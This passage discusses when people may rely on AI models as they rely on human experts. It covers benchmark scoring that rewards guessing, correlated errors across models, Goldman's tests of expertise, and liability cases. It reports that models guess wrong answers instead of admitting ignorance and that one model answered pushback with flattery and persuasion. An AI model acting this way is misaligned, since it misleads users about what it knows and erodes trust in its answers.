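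Models also guess when they have access to search. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly on Google's FACTS Search test, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to 59%, Gemini 3 Pro to 73% and Claude Opus 4.1 to 23%. For the emergency residents, the share was 41% from memory and about 80% after using Google, though they searched only for questions they had already failed. By this measure, the doctors were no better than most of the models at knowing when not to answer.

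### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests give credit for right answers and none for wrong answers or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that under this rule a model should never decline to answer. Even a 1 in 365 chance of guessing someone's birthday gives a higher expected score than saying nothing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

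Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong. The second scores 76% on accuracy and the first 70%, so anyone choosing by accuracy will pick the model that misled its users 24 times. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The problem remains when models can search, because guessing can still raise their scores when a search finds no answer.

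Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. One that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline. With this penalty, the guesser in the example gets 76 − 72 = 4 points and the cautious model keeps its 70.

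The next table applies the rule to the FACTS Search results that Cheng and colleagues published. Scores are per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Score at *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) | Score at *t* = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 48.4 | −22.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 38.1 | −41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2 | 43.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 65.0 | 40.7 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | −30.5 | −220.7 |
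| GPT-5.1 | 62.4 | −11.4 | −159.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro stays first at the lower threshold, but Claude Opus 4.1 overtakes GPT-5 despite answering far fewer questions correctly. At the higher threshold, Opus 4.1 ranks first of the six, and every model scores lower than it would have by declining every question. This is somewhat unfair, because nobody told the models about a penalty, and they might have declined more often if told. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question for this reason. One could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model becomes more careful as the penalty rises.

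They show that tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models results from that reward. Developers can train for things that benchmarks don't reward. Still, the analysis came mostly from researchers at OpenAI, and a year later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a guessing rate of 92%, so explaining the incentive evidently didn't remove it.

Not every task calls for a penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that in programming, for example, attempts that might fail can be useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a reader who doesn't check a made-up date may never learn that it was wrong.

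### The cost of declining too often

A model can avoid every error by never answering. The main AA-Omniscience score subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. In 2025, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. No real model did this, and even the most reluctant one attempted 42% of the questions, but the example shows why a score that penalizes errors should be reported alongside accuracy.

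The penalty rule also treats declining as free, which it isn't for the person who asked. They have to look elsewhere, and may end up with a worse source or none at all. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and declining costs *d*, answering is better when

$$c > \frac{L - d}{L + 1}$$

With *L* = 3 and *d* = 0, the threshold is again 75%. If declining loses 1 point, as much as a right answer earns, the threshold falls to 50%. When a model declines, someone with no doctor within reach may lose much more than someone with a good reference book. The harm from an error also varies, since a wrong dose matters more than a wrong release date. An expert who knows her client can adjust for both. Kalai and colleagues think setting a penalty for each situation is impractical, so they would accept a stated threshold even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

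Declining to answer is also a crude way to express doubt. A model that doesn't know Kalai's exact birthday could still correctly say that it is in autumn. It could also ask what the user needs the answer for, or leave out the one detail it can't confirm. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" doesn't capture these options. The adviser described earlier answered every question but marked the doubtful answers, and neither plain accuracy nor the penalty rule would give any credit for those marks.

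## Why people may rely on an expert, and whether the reasons carry over to a model

A client whose adviser doesn't say which answers are doubtful has to decide how far to trust the adviser as a whole. People routinely do this with doctors and lawyers, and whether their trust is justified depends on what they know about the adviser.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably believe one expert over another when the two disagree. He was answering John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a patient who can't follow the doctor's reasons may still have reasons of her own for thinking that the doctor's are good. He listed five places to look for them:

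- the arguments that the experts give
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman wrote about choosing between rivals, but the same evidence bears on whether to rely on a single adviser, human or not.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

Laypeople usually can't judge the premises of a technical argument. Goldman argues that they can still draw a weaker inference from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of greater knowledge, since a well-coached witness can give them.

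A language model replies quickly and fluently on almost any subject. Axios describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group staff challenged a model's answers they believed were wrong. The more they pushed back, the more its replies used persuasion, including flattery. So how well a model defends an answer is little evidence that the answer is right.

Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. Models pass exams too. GPT-4o did very well on medical exam questions, but a passage that didn't apply to the case could still mislead it. We can infer more from a person's pass than from a model's, because medical exams don't test many abilities that people have and models may lack, such as telling a plant from a comic-book character.

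Goldman also thinks that people trained by proven experts probably have similar expertise. A model's proven skill is a less reliable sign that its next version will be as good. GPT-5.1, for example, did worse than GPT-5 on FACTS Search.

Financial interests may bias a model less than a human expert. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model earns no consulting fees. But the company that trains it has commercial interests, and Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that developers optimize for goals such as speed and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth. If every company does this, asking a rival's model won't expose the problem. Goldman makes the same point about a bias that affects a whole profession.

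### Test results as a track record

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. A layperson can't mark the expert's answers when they are given, but he argues that some questions get easier with time. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can check by looking up. Similarly, a patient can notice that a treatment worked.

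He admits that people can seldom use this method. A juror can't investigate the expert witnesses' records, and a patient can do little more, because nobody publishes how often a particular family doctor's answers are right. The method is much easier to use with models, because researchers publish the models' test results. Someone choosing between two chatbots can compare their error rates, which almost nobody choosing between two lawyers can do. This is the best reply to the claim that people can only trust a model blindly.

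A good record is a reason to rely on an expert or a model only if it covers similar questions. GPT-5 with search missed over four times as many questions on FACTS Search as on SimpleQA, and a user doesn't know which test resembles her own question. A doctor's reputation is vague, but it comes from treating patients similar to those who rely on it.

Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, raise two further problems. Test material may already be in a model's training data, and average scores don't show how much a model's performance varies or how large its errors are. For example, two advisers who each got five doses wrong in 100 would have the same score, even if one was never off by more than a few milligrams and the other once recommended ten times the right amount. The paper compares a leading model with human experts on a data analysis task that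 required writing code. The experts did better on average and varied less.

### What a second opinion is worth

Goldman shows that agreement between advisers can be worthless, so asking a second adviser may not help when the first one's record is unclear. Suppose a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a thousand of them adds nothing to hearing from him.

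The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Let *H* be a claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two advisers each believing it. The strength of their joint testimony is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The second fraction measures what *Y* adds. It is greater than 1 only if *Y* is more likely to agree with *X* when *X* is right than when *X* is wrong. A follower agrees with *X* either way, so for him the fraction is exactly 1.

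Real advisers fall somewhere between followers and strangers. Suppose two of them each get yes/no questions right 90% of the time, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Both are wrong with probability 0.01 + 0.09*ρ* and both are right with probability 0.81 + 0.09*ρ*. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

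$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.81 + 0.09\rho}{0.82 + 0.18\rho}$$

For larger groups, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for how many independent advisers a group of *n* amounts to:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation of errors | Chance that two who agree are right | Three advisers count as |
|---|---|---|
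| 0 | 98.8% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 96.7% | 2.1 |
| 0.56 | 93.4% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 90.0% | 1.0 |

Hossain and colleagues measured the 0.56 by having GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of only about 0.2, so the better models were less independent. The effective number describes how much information the votes contain, and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

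### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when different companies had built them.

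Consulting several models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The vote fell short even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

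Even unanimity among models is weaker evidence than it looks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so the models may have been right on some of the items counted as wrong.

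Some models' errors overlap very little. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, though a group of other models correlated at 0.90. It is hard to know in advance which pairs are independent, since Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair in Kohli's study.

The models in these tests seem to have worked without search. Search could make their errors less alike if they read different pages. But if they all find the same wrong page, their agreement adds no evidence, just as when people pass on a rumour, another of Goldman's examples.

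### Whether human experts are any more independent

Human experts share textbooks, teachers and guidelines. Goldman says it is extremely common for two people in one field to have been influenced by the same third expert, and he thinks laypeople shouldn't assume that experts are independent. People may make the same mistakes even without shared training. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe a 1986 experiment with 27 independently developed versions of a program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than expected by chance. One explanation is that some inputs are harder for everyone.

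People still seem to be more independent than models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide as much information as four to six independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. But these annotators weren't experts with a common education, and the answer key came from the same crowd. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 can mislead because two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

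The more useful comparison may be between a person and a model. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five models from 2024 or earlier on 2,133 written cases. Most of the models beat the average physician, but a physician often caught what a model missed. A physician listed the right diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, and in 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed entirely. The drop shows that some cases are hard for both. Adding one model to a group of physicians improved the group's diagnoses.

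This independence is easy to lose. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. Someone who wants an independent second opinion from a model should therefore not show it the first one.

Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure how often clinicians and a model are wrong on the same cases before they adopt the model. Hospitals would record what clinicians conclude without the model and run the model on the same cases. In the researchers' invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. If the hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5%, the model is catching fewer of the clinicians' mistakes than its accuracy suggests.

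### One error and many users

Correlated errors also matter to society when many people consult the same adviser. Suppose 1,000 patients ask the same question, and each doctor, like the model, has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If each patient asks a different doctor and the doctors err independently, about 50 patients will get a wrong answer. If all of them ask the model and it always gives the same answer, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 get a wrong answer, and otherwise none do. The average is 50 in both cases, but relying on one model makes it far more likely that everyone is misled at once.

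This example oversimplifies both professions and models. A profession can follow a mistaken guideline for years, and a model may give different answers to the same question. Using several models also helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If each firm had picked a quarter at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and good human recruiters would have rejected them too.

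Central control also has the advantage that a company can correct a model for all its users at once, while a profession has to retrain its members one by one. But the company first has to find the error, and a user who asks a friend for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer because the friend used the same product.

### What people go by when they don't check

Most users don't check error rates or correlations. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) reviews research suggesting that people judge AI by its fluency, tone and apparent authority, and often overlook inaccuracies that nobody corrects. Shao points out that researchers haven't yet tested whether this makes AI's false statements more persuasive than human ones. Some people may not realize they are relying on AI. In one survey Shao cites, 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features, but only 64% knew it.

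Citations ought to help readers check an answer, and sometimes one click would be enough to catch an error. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented a story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, and cited the April Fool's article it came from. But checking everything in a typical AI Overview would take over an hour at the pace of HalluHard's human graders.

People don't always check, even when they have a good reason to. Many participants in the flight manual experiment copied a wrong answer even though correct answers earned a bonus. According to Axios, a March 2026 paper found that service workers neglected to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Training may not be enough either. In a randomized trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, physicians who received wrong recommendations from a model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy,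 despite 20 hours of instruction in AI.

People also judge doctors by their manner, including how confident they sound, but they are usually choosing among doctors who have already passed a test of knowledge. Someone who trusts a model because it sounds confident has no such guarantee.

### Who answers for a mistake

People may also rely on a professional because she has something to lose. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions made up by ChatGPT and then stood by those decisions. The lawyers were responsible for the brief regardless of how it was drafted. This responsibility is part of why a client can leave the citations to a lawyer. It gives the lawyer a reason to check them, though the case shows that it doesn't guarantee she will.

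A model can't pay a fine or lose a licence, so its users depend on the company behind it to answer for its mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling, but linked to a page with the correct policy. The airline argued that he could have found the right information there, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to compensate him. It saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a company's website against another.

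The ruling protected a person who relied on an answer without opening the link, as people do with experts. But the precedent is narrow because the chatbot dated from 2022 and may not have been a language model, the sum was a few hundred dollars, and the airline was giving information about its own fares. A general chatbot that summarizes other people's pages about medicine is a harder case.

### Judging a computer by the standard of a reasonable person

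In *Reasonable Robots*, the law professor Ryan Abbott (2020) makes a proposal about liability for harm caused by AI that resembles the comparison with an expert. As he describes current law, suppliers are strictly liable for harm their AI causes, even if they took reasonable care. A person who causes the same harm is usually liable only for negligence, that is, for falling short of what a reasonable person would have done. Abbott thinks AI could become much safer than people, and that the law should then encourage its use by holding suppliers to the negligence standard too.

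Courts would judge what the computer did and ignore how it works. InnovationAus' *A reasonable robot in the eyes of the law* gives Abbott's example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. If the car had no good reason and a reasonable person wouldn't have done it, there is liability. Abbott considers this simpler than proving that a design was defective. For a chatbot that recommends a wrong dose, the test would be whether a reasonable adviser would have recommended it.

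Much then depends on who that adviser is. A friend who searched the web might reasonably get a dose wrong, but a doctor is held to a higher standard. A company that markets its model as an expert could hardly ask a court to judge the model by the standard for a friend. The higher standard would still allow some errors, because competent doctors make them. But mistakes that no competent person would make, such as inventing a reference, would count against the company even if its model made fewer errors overall.

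Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that drastic reforms of liability for robots in general are ahistorical, contrary to the basic goals of accident law, and unnecessary for protecting victims. His title plays on an old doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself when that kind of accident doesn't normally happen without negligence. If courts can already reason this way, they may not need a new standard to avoid long disputes about software.

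Guerra and Pi's economic analysis in *Tort Law for Robots* (2024) gives Abbott's approach some support. They argue that the best rule depends on how widely people have adopted a technology, and find that a negligence standard tailored to automated technology gives the right incentives to take care while adoption is incomplete. They also consider manufacturers' incentive to research safer technology, which a standard based on human performance could weaken once a machine has met it.

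The case for a stricter standard rests on how a model differs from a person. One model's error can reach a great many people, and its supplier is in the best position to find the error, fix it for everyone and spread the cost of the harm. Under a negligence rule, people harmed by a mistake that a reasonable doctor might also have made would bear the loss themselves. But strict liability could make suppliers withdraw useful advice or have their models decline too many questions, and some users would then turn to worse sources. Whether strict liability would do more good than harm probably depends on how much harm an error can do.

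Once computers are safer than people, Abbott would also judge people by the computer's standard. A doctor who answered from memory and got it wrong could then be negligent if a model with search would have got it right.
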